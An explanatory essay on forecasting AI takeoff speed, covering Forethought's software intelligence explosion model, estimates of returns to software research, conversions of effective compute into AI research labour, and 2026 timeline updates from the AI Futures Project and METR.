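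Forethought expects data quality to become harder to improve once it reaches the "human-quality ceiling", the level of the best demonstrations that human experts can provide. Until then, developers can pay experts or filter existing text, but beyond that level AI systems have to create better examples than any that exist. There is also less training data about new techniques than about the transformer, which today's models learned about from millions of posts and programs.

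Forethought thinks this would slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating. If successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and poorer data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the last. The argument depends on the penalty staying the same. If each round of better data took twice as long to produce as the one before, the acceleration would disappear. Forethought gives reasons to expect a roughly constant penalty but has no measurements above the human level. Its best evidence is that software progress may not have slowed in areas where training data is already close to human level.

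Patel and Han report a more optimistic point from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Many past improvements in data came from changing the training text and checking whether the model got better, which automated researchers could do on a large scale. Each test would still need compute, so how much they could speed up this work would depend partly on how small a useful experiment can be.

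## How takeoff models turn effective compute into research labour

Once AI systems do the work of AI researchers, better software increases the amount of research done, which in turn improves the software. To forecast the speed of this loop, a modeller has to decide how much research a given amount of effective compute can produce. Effective compute is a single number, but research labour depends on a team's size, working speed and skill. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the two key uncertainties in such forecasts are how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate and how to measure algorithmic progress.

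### The loop as an equation

Forethought's forecast of a software intelligence explosion, by Davidson and Houlden, keeps the number of chips fixed and follows one quantity, S, the level of AI software. Three equations describe the loop:

Ṡ = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = L^α · K^(1−α)

L = d · S

Ṡ is the rate at which S rises. R is the research input, which combines cognitive labour L with compute for experiments K. The exponent α is the weight on labour, and Forethought sets it to 0.5, which gives labour and compute equal weight. λ is the penalty for working in parallel, set to 0.6. β is how quickly improvements get harder to find as software improves, and its median value is 0.25. The third equation creates a feedback loop, because AI systems do all the research and better software therefore means proportionally more labour. The constants a and d only make the model start at the right speed.

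The second equation assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so a fixed K slows research but does not put a ceiling on it. With K fixed, the three equations combine into one for the growth rate of software:

Ṡ / S = constant × S^(λα − β)

Growth speeds up if λα is larger than β, that is, if r, the returns to software research, is above 1. At the median values, λα is 0.3, β is 0.25 and r is 1.2. Each doubling of software then raises the pace of progress by about 3.5% (a factor of 2^0.05), so the pace doubles only after 20 doublings of software. Forethought uses a figure of about five doublings in its variant with shorter training runs, but this assumes a more favourable r of 2.5.

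In the median case, software was doubling every three months before full automation. Automation makes progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling afterwards takes about 11 days. Each later doubling takes 3.4% less time than the one before. Infinitely many of these doublings would take 11 months in total, so the equation predicts infinitely good software within a year.

To avoid this, Forethought lowers r by a fixed amount with each doubling, so that r reaches zero at the limit of software. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 a sixth of the way to that limit. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, progress accelerates for about the first two and then slows down.

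Forethought ran the model many times with different parameter values. In about 60% of runs, at least three years' worth of AI progress at the recent rate happens within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years' worth does. Forethought attributes only half of recent progress to software, so three years' worth of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

### Nine hundred times the labour

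The starting system in this forecast replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much cognitive labour, but it makes progress only about 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. The copies contribute less because the parallel penalty λ applies only to them, since a researcher who thinks faster does not duplicate anyone else's work.

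The same 900-fold increase would have a different effect if it came in another form:

| Form of the increase | Calculation | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 900 times as many copies | 900^0.3 | 7.7× |
| 30 times as many copies, 30 times the speed | 30^0.3 × 30^0.5 | 15× |
| 900 times the speed | 900^0.5 | 30× |

In this model, doubling every researcher's speed is worth as much as having 3.2 times as many researchers. The formula probably overstates the value of speed, because fast researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish. Even allowing for that, a forecaster can't multiply the number of copies by their speed and treat the product as the amount of research labour.

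Forethought treats the factor of 15 as one estimate among several. Five AI researchers' survey guesses imply 10× when they estimated the total speed-up directly and 28× when they estimated its sources separately. A calculation based on interviews with researchers about working with less compute gives 21×. The forecast uses a range of 2× to 32×, with a median of 8×, partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements.

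### What counts as a doubling of software

In the loop, all labour is proportional to software (S), so S needs a unit that covers copies, speed and skill. Forethought measures S in parallel copies. S doubles when the same compute can run twice as many copies of the AI. An improvement that makes the AI smarter or faster instead counts as a doubling if it speeds up progress as much as doubling the number of copies would.

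This makes S a different quantity from A, the compute-equivalent gain in training. To get from A to S, Forethought asks how many doublings of parallel copies would be as useful as one doubling of training efficiency, if the developer uses that gain to train a model with twice the effective compute. Toy machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. The forecast uses 2, so doubling effective training compute is as useful as having four times as many copies, and multiplying it by ten is as useful as having a hundred times as many.

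The three-month doubling time depends on this choice. Forethought starts with an estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, and shortens this to six to allow for post-training. It then halves the six months to three, because it counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software. With a conversion factor of 1, software would double every six months, and everything after full automation would happen half as fast. Using 2 instead of 1 also raises the estimate of r, which determines whether progress accelerates.

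The model has a single variable for software only because it starts from an assumption about how many copies a capability gain is worth.

### Greenblatt's conversion

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute could give an AI workforce 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and higher quality, all at once. Measured by rank among human professionals, he guesses that quality would improve 20-fold, as in going from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 50th. He prefers to measure quality in standard deviations of ability within a profession, and a tenfold increase in effective compute would add about 1.2 of these. He presents this mix of improvements as feasible, but not necessarily the best.

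In Greenblatt's median forecast, software alone would raise effective compute by six orders of magnitude in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. He imagines a company starting that year with 20,000 parallel copies of its AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person and about as good as the tenth-best human research scientist. After a year it would have 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, each about six standard deviations above the best humans. Forethought uses his conversion from effective compute into the number, speed and ability of AI copies to describe where the software intelligence explosion it models might lead.

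Most of Greenblatt's evidence concerns quality. On five exams with a known spread of human scores, GPT-4 scored between 0.5 and 1.9 standard deviations higher than GPT-3.5, with an average gain of 1.2. He estimates the gap between the two models at 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Among OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3, each successive model scored about one standard deviation higher in programming and mathematics contests. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt guesses that the increase from o1-preview to o1 was about as large.

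Two other comparisons suggest larger gains. Among people, a brain 12% larger is associated with an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. A tenfold increase in brain volume is about 20 such steps, or six standard deviations. A tenfold increase in training compute would therefore add six standard deviations if compute is proportional to brain volume, or three if it grows with the square of the volume. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the 1,000th best human to slightly above the best between hours 15 and 40 of a training run, which implies about four standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. Greenblatt thinks comparing two moments of one run can make progress look too fast. He gives most weight to the trend in language models because he expects automated research to continue it, at least at first.

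Greenblatt doubts both measures of quality. Rank underestimates progress above the human range, since the best Go program would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Standard deviations probably overestimate progress near the top of the human range. The best person in a profession of two million is about five standard deviations above the median, and human variation probably runs out at seven to nine, but his example goes up to 11. He also warns that returns to extra ability may diminish sharply just beyond the human range, even if there is no sign of this within it. He attaches "huge error bars" to the 1.2 figure.

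There is less evidence for the number of copies than for their quality. Greenblatt argues that some work benefits from parallelism and that developers will want smaller models in order to shorten training runs, but neither argument implies a factor of 3. His exam evidence compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which by his account cost about 20 times as much per token to run. In his conversion, however, quality rises by a similar amount while the cost of running a copy falls by two-thirds.

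Under the square-root rule, a method that gets ten times as much out of each parameter makes the better model about a third as large, so the same chips can run about three times as many copies. A method that gets ten times as much out of each training token makes the model about three times as large, so the same chips can run only about a third as many. Both methods multiply effective compute by ten, but the first leaves the developer with ten times as many copies as the second.

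Greenblatt's and Forethought's conversions can be compared by putting both into the growth equation. Forethought treats a tenfold increase in effective compute as equivalent to a hundred times as many copies, which makes progress 100^0.3, or about 4, times as fast. Greenblatt's increases in copies and speed give 3^0.3 × 1.25^0.5, or about 1.55. To match Forethought's result, the rise in quality would have to speed up progress by a further factor of about 2.6. In the online discussion of the forecast, a co-author estimated this factor at 2.2, using a survey of laboratory researchers and Greenblatt's figures. The total is then 3.4, close to Forethought's 4, although both conversions depend on guesses about how much better the best human researchers are than typical ones.

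### A better researcher as many average ones

A reader in the same discussion objected to the unit itself, arguing that a few months into an intelligence explosion, the best AI researchers might make advances each month that no number of human-level researchers could make in a month. Someone who could memorise and understand the entire internet would find many ideas easy that everyone else had missed, so we could predict little about that person's progress from the rate at which human researchers use up easy ideas. Tadepalli makes a similar point about people who already exist by comparing Alec Radford with a crowd of first-year students.

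Forethought cites figures from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, that show how much skill could matter. In that scenario, an AI that matches the best human programmers speeds up progress 5-fold, and one that matches the best human researchers speeds it up 417-fold. The second system has as many copies as Forethought's starting system and runs at the same speed, but the growth equation gives the starting system only a 15-fold speed-up. If both numbers were right, the difference in skill would multiply the speed-up by a further 28. By the growth equation, getting the same gain from copies alone would take more than 60,000 times as many.

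The author who replied agreed that much, and probably most, of the progress would come from better researchers. He explained that the model needs an exchange rate only for small steps, such as how many average people equal someone slightly above average, and not for how many equal a genius. Suppose that one standard deviation of ability is worth three times as many researchers and makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If every further standard deviation has the same effect, six of them make progress 11 times as fast, and the model counts this as 729 times as many copies. He conceded that no number of average researchers could achieve such a speed-up. The model unrealistically assumes both that quality converts into copies and that extra copies keep helping at the same rate without limit, and he hopes that these two errors roughly cancel.

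This is a good reply for gains in quality, as long as each standard deviation keeps multiplying the pace by the same factor. There is no evidence on whether it does above the human range. The author granted that returns there could be higher, since a researcher who is better than everyone else has no competition for the newly reachable ideas. He suggested looking for this effect in people by comparing the tenth-best researcher with the best.

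The two errors don't cancel when gains arrive as copies. If developers improve S by storing a model's numbers less precisely or by writing faster kernels, they get more copies of the same researcher, and nothing offsets the overly optimistic assumption that the 700th copy helps as much in proportion as the third. This takeoff model's forecast of S is therefore more believable if most of the gains are in capability rather than efficiency, but we can't tell from S which is the case.

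### Tasks and research taste

Other takeoff models convert effective compute into research labour at a different point. Davidson's earlier compute-centric model (2023) and Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) use effective compute to determine which tasks AI can do. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses it to determine how well AI does research.

| Model | What effective compute determines | Where research skill enters |
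|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | The share of AI research tasks that AI can do | More skill means more automated tasks |
| *GATE* | The share of tasks in the whole economy that AI can do | More skill means more automated tasks, until AI does them all |
| Forethought, 2025 | How useful the AI workforce is, in parallel copies | The modellers convert it into copies |
| AI Futures Model, as of 2026 | Coding ability and "research taste" | It multiplies what each experiment is worth |

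As the AI Futures Project describes it, Davidson's 2023 model starts with an estimate, based on the human brain, of the training compute that human-level AI would need. The model divides AI software and hardware research into many tasks, and includes a guess at how much more effective compute AI would need to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. The share of automated tasks, the compute for running AI workers and the compute for experiments then determine how fast software efficiency grows. Multiplying software efficiency by training compute gives effective compute, which determines how many tasks AI can do next.

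In *GATE*, the feedback loop runs through the whole economy. According to Epoch AI's documentation, investment adds to the stock of effective compute, which automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Golub, who reviewed the model, describes the stock as covering efficiency gains in both hardware and software.

Both models separate the number of AI workers from the range of work they can do, much as Tadepalli proposes. But a task counts as automated whether an AI can do it slightly better than a person or far better. In *GATE*, training compute is useful mainly because it automates more tasks, so the compute used for training falls to zero once AI can do everything. Its developers warn that its predictions will probably be poor near and beyond full automation, which is where a software intelligence explosion would take place.

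The AI Futures Model has an explicit variable for research skill. Research taste is the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from them. Each tenfold increase in effective compute raises an AI's taste by a fixed number of standard deviations, and each standard deviation multiplies the value of its research by a fixed factor. The model then calculates

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

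and puts research effort in place of R^λ in an equation like Forethought's for the growth of software. AI systems replace any human researchers whose taste is worse than theirs, and the company's taste is the average over everyone who remains. The modellers admit that a simple average may undervalue the few people who set a laboratory's direction.

The AI Futures Project's approach does not require converting a better researcher into an equivalent number of copies, and the project considers this approach more useful. It contrasts this with Davidson and Houlden's approach, which relies mainly on how much more efficiently AI systems reach the same performance. As coding gets faster, a fixed supply of compute for experiments increasingly limits throughput, so more copies and more speed add little, but research taste can keep raising the value of each experiment.

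The two models have a similar mathematical form. If taste grows as S^m while compute and throughput stay fixed, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(m − β). This is Forethought's equation with m in place of λα, and progress accelerates if m is larger than β. Forethought's model uses an exchange rate between quality and copies, while the other model uses one between effective compute and the value of an experiment. Both models assume that each standard deviation multiplies research output by the same factor, even beyond the human range.

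### The 2026 forecasts

The AI Futures Model must also estimate how much effective compute an AI would need to replace a company's whole programming staff. It originally did this by extrapolating METR's time horizons, the length of the coding tasks that models can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) consider this method serviceable but weak, because it is unclear what time horizon would be long enough. They therefore added two other methods in August, based on revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

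In a simplified version of the uplift method, the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 when AI replaces the programmers. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so AI would replace the programmers in May 2028. The full model gives similar dates with all three methods. In the August version, a software improvement doesn't make the AI better until after a training run, which lowers the chance of a very fast takeoff.

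In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. They stress that speeding up progress 1.7-fold takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. With Forethought's exponents, speeding up software progress by that much would require about six times as many researchers, or researchers who think about three times as fast.

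The estimate surprised the modellers. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. In response, they kept only the simulated histories that match METR's figure. In those, the median date for an AI that makes all human researchers at a company obsolete is February 2027. The median date is later if the histories must also show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. A simple extrapolation of research taste, with no further acceleration, gives July or September 2027.

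METR's estimate is a weak basis for such an exact conversion. METR would not be surprised by any overall pace between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. It measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Inferring research taste from such scores assumes that skill at choosing good experiments improves in step with skill at solving clearly stated problems.

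Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to a later step in the forecast. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their model gets there from automated AI research by treating general ability as another milestone that more AI research will reach. People who expect slower progress usually dispute this assumption, because AI may need data from other fields that research inside an AI company can't supply. Tadepalli points out that METR's report has no evidence on this question, so it should not change the mind of anyone who expected progress to stall at that stage.

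Tadepalli also thinks growth in compute for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. In the AI Futures Model, more compute raises experiment throughput and better AI raises research taste, and either could have produced the faster pace. If Anthropic's extra chips contributed more to the acceleration than METR guessed, then filtering the model on a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI overestimates the research skill of late-2026 systems and makes every later date in the forecast too early.

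## How the mixture biases estimates of returns to software research

Whether a takeoff model predicts acceleration depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. The usual estimate compares how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, which requires deciding how much progress to attribute to compute. The estimate is too high if bigger training runs produced part of the measured improvement, or if that improvement includes one-time savings. It is too low if the measured improvement leaves out gains in what AI systems can do.

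### Why the threshold is 1

Most estimates start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency A. On the right, I is research input and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. As in Forethought's growth model, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and a λ below 1 represents a penalty for working in parallel. The returns to software research are r = λ/β.

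Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the research workforce, and that there is no penalty for working in parallel (λ = 1). If r is 2, each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.41 times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers share the work. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. If r is 1, the workforce grows as fast as the amount of research needed, and every doubling takes 12 months. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, so the next three take 24, 48 and 96 months. A penalty for parallel work makes these times change more slowly, but the threshold between speeding up and slowing down is still r = 1.

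This threshold assumes that A measures how efficiently the chips run AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that the best-known estimate, for computer vision, measures training efficiency instead, so 1 is not an exact threshold for it. If doubling A multiplies research input by 2^k, progress accelerates when r is larger than 1/k.

For training efficiency, k depends on what the developer does with the gain. If the developer runs more copies, then by the square-root rule, making training four times as efficient may only double the number of copies, so k is 0.5 and the threshold is 2. If the developer trains a better model instead, and each doubling of training efficiency is as useful as four times as many copies, k is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. An r of 1.4 for training efficiency is therefore well below the threshold in the first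 case and nearly three times the threshold in the second.

### Chess engines, vision and other software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software, whose outputs are not all the same kind of quantity. SAT solvers look for values that make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best solution under a set of linear constraints.

| Software | What the output measures | Pace of improvement | Estimate of r | Output growth divided by input growth |
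|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | Playing strength, converted into running speed | About 55% a year | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | Training efficiency | Doubles every 9 months | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | Efficiency in the use of training examples | Doubles every 11 months | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | Running speed | Doubles every 2 years | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 4.17 |
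| Linear programming | Running speed | Doubles every 6.3 years | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 1.51 |

Brackets show 90% intervals. The last column uses a shortcut: when software and research input both grow at steady exponential rates, r equals the ratio of the two rates.

The shortcut fails badly for chess. Software efficiency grew 55% a year and research input grew 23%. Dividing the first by the second gives returns of 2.4, but a model fitted to 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength gives 0.83. The estimates differ because chess software was not growing at a steady rate. With the fitted values of λ and β, input growth of 23% a year is too slow to sustain software growth of 55%, so the software growth rate would fall by about a sixth each year. A forecaster who used the shortcut would have expected acceleration, but the better estimate predicts a slowdown.

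Epoch AI gives the chess estimate the most weight because it has the best data, and treats it as weak evidence against a software intelligence explosion. But the estimate's measure of output mixes performance and efficiency. Erdil and colleagues count every 99 points of chess rating as a doubling of speed, because doubling the engine's speed raises its rating by about that much. They measure input by the number of tests per day that developers ran on proposed changes, and tests need compute. If AI multiplied the number of researchers while the number of chips stayed fixed, the number of tests would grow much less than the workforce, so an r based on tests doesn't show how much extra researchers alone would contribute.

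Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate for each of the other four kinds of software. They combined it with the number of people publishing on the subject and a very broad starting assumption, a 90% interval for r of 0.03 to 37.5. Only SAT solvers have a resulting interval entirely above 1, and their output data are the weakest. Their two-year doubling time combines a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the assumption that hardware doubles every two years.

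The choice of research input can raise or lower the estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow measures of a new field often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. Suppose software doubles four times while the number of researchers at leading laboratories also doubles four times and the number in the whole field doubles twice. The estimate of r is 1 using laboratory researchers and 2 using the whole field. If laboratories rely heavily on outside ideas, the estimate of 1 is too low.

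### From 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought starts with the vision estimate and adjusts it in five steps to get the median r of 1.2 in its forecast:

| Step | Change | r |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | Starting point | 1.4 |
| Count the value of better capabilities | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Include post-training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Hold compute for experiments fixed | × about 0.75 | 3 |
| Hold the scale of hardware fixed | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
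| Allow for returns getting worse | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first step sets k to 2, but it doubles r and keeps the threshold at 1 instead of lowering the threshold to 0.5. This assumes that a developer turns a twofold training saving into a model with twice the effective compute, which is possible only if the saving carries over to levels of capability that nobody has reached.

The factor for post-training is close to the one Forethought uses when it shortens the doubling time of training efficiency from eight or nine months to six. It raises research output but leaves research input unchanged. If the number of people working on post-training grew faster than the number in the original study, input should rise faster too, and the factor of 1.45 is too high.

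Forethought then lowers its estimate of r from 4 to 3, as a compromise between two views of which experiments matter. Its growth model gives labour and compute equal weight. If compute for experiments had grown as fast as the research staff, half of the past growth in research input would have come from compute, and r for researchers alone would fall from 4 to 2. If compute had grown twice as fast, r would fall to 1.3. But the number of near-frontier experiments has hardly grown, so if only those matter, compute contributed almost nothing to the growth in research input and r should stay at 4.

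The last step applies the forecast's straight-line fall in r to the years before full automation. If software is ten orders of magnitude from its limits, an r of 1.7 falls by 0.17 for each order of magnitude, or by about 0.5 over the three orders of magnitude that Forethought expects by 2030.

Forethought then assumes a log-uniform distribution for r from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 58% chance that r is above 1. This probability depends heavily on individual steps in the estimate. Leaving out the hardware step and scaling the range in proportion gives a median of 2.1 and an 84% chance that r is above 1. Valuing a doubling of training efficiency the same as a doubling of copies gives a median of 0.6 and a 27% chance.

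An appendix to the forecast avoids that conversion by counting only reductions in running cost. It again starts with an r of 1.4. A fourfold gain in training efficiency makes a model of the same ability two to four times cheaper to run, so r falls to between 0.7 and 1.4, and Forethought uses about 1. It then raises this estimate to between 1 and 2 to account for distillation, pruning (removing parameters), less precise arithmetic, reusing stored results and sending easy tasks to smaller models. Forethought concludes that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1 without improvements in capabilities.

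But the appendix leaves out the main estimate's three downward adjustments, which account for fixed experiment compute, fixed hardware and worsening returns. Applying them proportionally would lower the appendix's range from 1 to 2 to about 0.3 to 0.6. Some methods of reducing running costs may need fewer large experiments, which would justify smaller adjustments. Even so, comparing the appendix's unadjusted range with the main estimate of 1.2 makes the forecast look much less dependent on capability gains than it is.

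Leaving out capability understates r as long as better AI systems do better research and their extra ability is more useful than the additional copies the developer could have run instead. The first condition almost certainly holds. The developer can choose to meet the second, because it does not have to train a more expensive model when running more copies of the old one would be more useful. The direction of this bias is therefore well established, but nobody has measured its size.

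### Compute growth credited to research

The hardware step addresses a different bias. The advantage of some algorithms grows as developers use more compute, even if nobody discovers anything new. Suppose that such an algorithm's measured advantage grows by γ% for every 1% increase in training compute. Write g_C for the growth rate of compute, g_A for the software growth that comes from new discoveries and g_R for the growth rate of research input. Measured software then grows at γ · g_C + g_A, and dividing by g_R gives

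measured r = g_A / g_R + γ · g_C / g_R

The first term is the return to discovery. The second is growth from using existing algorithms on more compute. An estimate that credits all software progress to research is too high by the second term.

The efficiency of the series of mixture-of-experts models grew 63% a year relative to LSTMs with no new discovery, which illustrates how large the second term can be. Growth of 63% is 0.49 a year on a logarithmic scale. If research input triples every year, it grows by 1.10 a year on the same scale, and the second term is the ratio of the two, 0.44. A study that found software also tripling every year would report an r of 1, of which 0.56 came from discovery. If the reference method were dense transformers instead of LSTMs, the second term would be zero.

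The direction of the bias depends on the sign of γ. For the switch from LSTMs to transformers, γ is positive. If the benefit of carefully filtered data shrinks with scale, γ is negative for that improvement, and an estimate based on it understates the returns to research. We can therefore know the direction of bias in an estimate for all software only if one type of improvement dominates. The evidence favours a positive γ for language-model loss up to 2023, but nobody has published the measurements needed to determine its sign for recent post-training.

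More years of the same kind of data would not help much, because compute and research effort have grown together. Erdil and colleagues had a similar problem with data on the American economy, where research input and productivity had a correlation of 0.974. Their 66 yearly observations were worth only about three independent ones for separating λ from β. They could not even rule out that measured research had no effect on productivity.

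### Fixing compute at an old level or a new one

Forethought's hardware step is meant to remove the second term. Forethought argues that each new scale of hardware gives researchers easy discoveries that nobody had looked for before, and that these discoveries would stop if hardware stopped growing. The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two doubling times for image recognition: nine months, from Epoch AI's fitted scaling law, and 16 months, from Hernandez and Brown's retraining of models to AlexNet's accuracy.

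The difference between those studies may have little to do with scale. They cover different years and use different methods, and the wide interval around the nine-month estimate includes 16 months. When Hernandez and Brown checked a harder accuracy target, which takes more compute to reach, they found nearly the same rate. If the advantage of newer networks grew with compute, progress should have been faster on the harder target.

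Later evidence from language models supports a correction of about the same size. Forethought's note on scale-dependent algorithms gives doubling times of 7 months with growing compute and 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Their ratio is 0.54, compared with 0.56 for image recognition. The agreement may well be a coincidence, since the slower rate depends almost entirely on the switch to transformers.

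Both corrections also use an old, low level of compute. Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy doesn't even keep compute constant, since by 2019 it took 1/44 as much as it originally had. A software intelligence explosion would start from the largest training runs to date, where an algorithm with a steeper scaling curve is worth much more.

In a hypothetical history, a field starts with LSTMs at 10¹⁸ FLOP and ends with transformers at 10²² FLOP, while cumulative research input doubles six times. The gains below come from the fitted curves for the two architectures.

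| How the gain is measured | Gain | Doublings | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| As compute grows from 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP | 340× | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 26× | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| With compute fixed at 10²² FLOP | 340× | 8.4 | 1.4 |

In this history, fixing compute at the old level changes the prediction from acceleration to a slowdown. The prediction is still acceleration if compute is fixed at the new level, because a laboratory that already has 10²² FLOP gets the full 340-fold gain as soon as it makes the discovery.

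The bias returns if the study covers only a later period. Suppose compute then grows to 10²⁴ FLOP while researchers discover nothing new. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM still rises from 340× to about 1,200×, or nearly two more doublings. A study of those years would attribute those doublings to research, even though software had not improved at any fixed level of compute.

So the hardware step removes too much if future discoveries are worth as much at today's scale as the transformer would have been. But the third row assumes that researchers with a fixed stock of chips would still make such discoveries. If Forethought is right that growth in hardware led researchers to them, research on fixed hardware would produce fewer, and the true r would be below 1.4 even with hardware fixed at a high level. Retraining old models can measure what a past discovery is worth at each scale,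 but it can't tell us how many discoveries people would have made with different hardware. There is a good case for some correction, but the factor of 9/16 is little more than a guess.

### Savings that run out

Past returns to software research overstate future returns when they include one-off throughput gains. Suppose a laboratory's software becomes 1,024 times as efficient, or doubles ten times, while its research input doubles eight times. Then r is 1.25. If two of the software doublings came from using 80% of its chips' capacity instead of 20%, only eight came from better algorithms, and r for algorithms alone is 1. Going from 80% to full use of the chips would raise efficiency by only another factor of 1.25.

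The direction of this bias is certain for any measure of software that includes throughput, such as the time or money a training run takes. The vision estimate avoids the bias because it counts arithmetic operations, but some of the items that Forethought adds for running cost are still affected. For example, a developer can reduce memory use fourfold by cutting the precision of a model's numbers from 16 bits to 4, but can't repeat that saving many times.

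A gain can also run out because it affects only one part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose total compute cost is the sum of two necessary processes:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose the two processes use the same amount of resources at first and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times as efficient makes the whole system 1.8 times as efficient, and even infinite efficiency in that process would only double the efficiency of the whole. A 1% improvement in the second process improves the whole by 0.5% at the start, but by only 0.09% after the tenfold gain. Estimates from the early years would therefore show strong returns just before progress stalled. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

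Better research tools can also bias estimates of r. In the simplest model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), raising the baseline productivity of research speeds up progress without changing whether progress feeds on itself. In the Jones equation, a tool that gives every researcher a one-time doubling of output makes software grow faster by a constant factor but leaves λ and β unchanged. A study that counts researchers but ignores their tools would record faster software progress with no growth in input, and could overestimate r.

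*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also finds that the feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback. A laboratory's recent pace is therefore poor evidence for either a high or a low r.

### Three times a year or ten

Cunningham and colleagues' own calibration keeps capability separate from efficiency, with no conversion into copies. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three terms is greater than 1:

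return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The first term is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They use 3× a year for both, so the term equals ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. For the third term, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which builds on the scale from the *Rosetta Stone* paper. Across models, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.72) adds about 6.5 ECI points, so multiplying it by ten adds about 15. They assume that multiplying software efficiency by the same factor has the same effect.

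The second term, how much more research gets done for each extra point of ECI, is the one they know least about. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, it must be above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that output actually rises 9% for each point a model gains in score. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in output, which is about what 16 successive increases of 9% would produce. With the 9% estimate, the product of the three terms is about 0.56, too low for a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely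 too high, but also that the response to each point has been rising.

Replacing 3× a year with Epoch AI's estimate of 10× reverses this conclusion. If research effort still triples every year, the return to research becomes ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7% per point, which is below the rough estimate of 9%. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, staff output would have to rise 3.2-fold, compared with about 12-fold at the 3× rate.

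For the same research input, a higher output growth rate gives a higher r. But the 3× figure covers pre-training up to 2023, while the 10× figure also includes post-training and the data used for it. Using the 10× figure therefore requires counting the people, purchased data and compute that went into post-training as research input. Forecasters will overestimate r if they combine the broad measure of output with the narrow measure of input, and underestimate it if they do the reverse.

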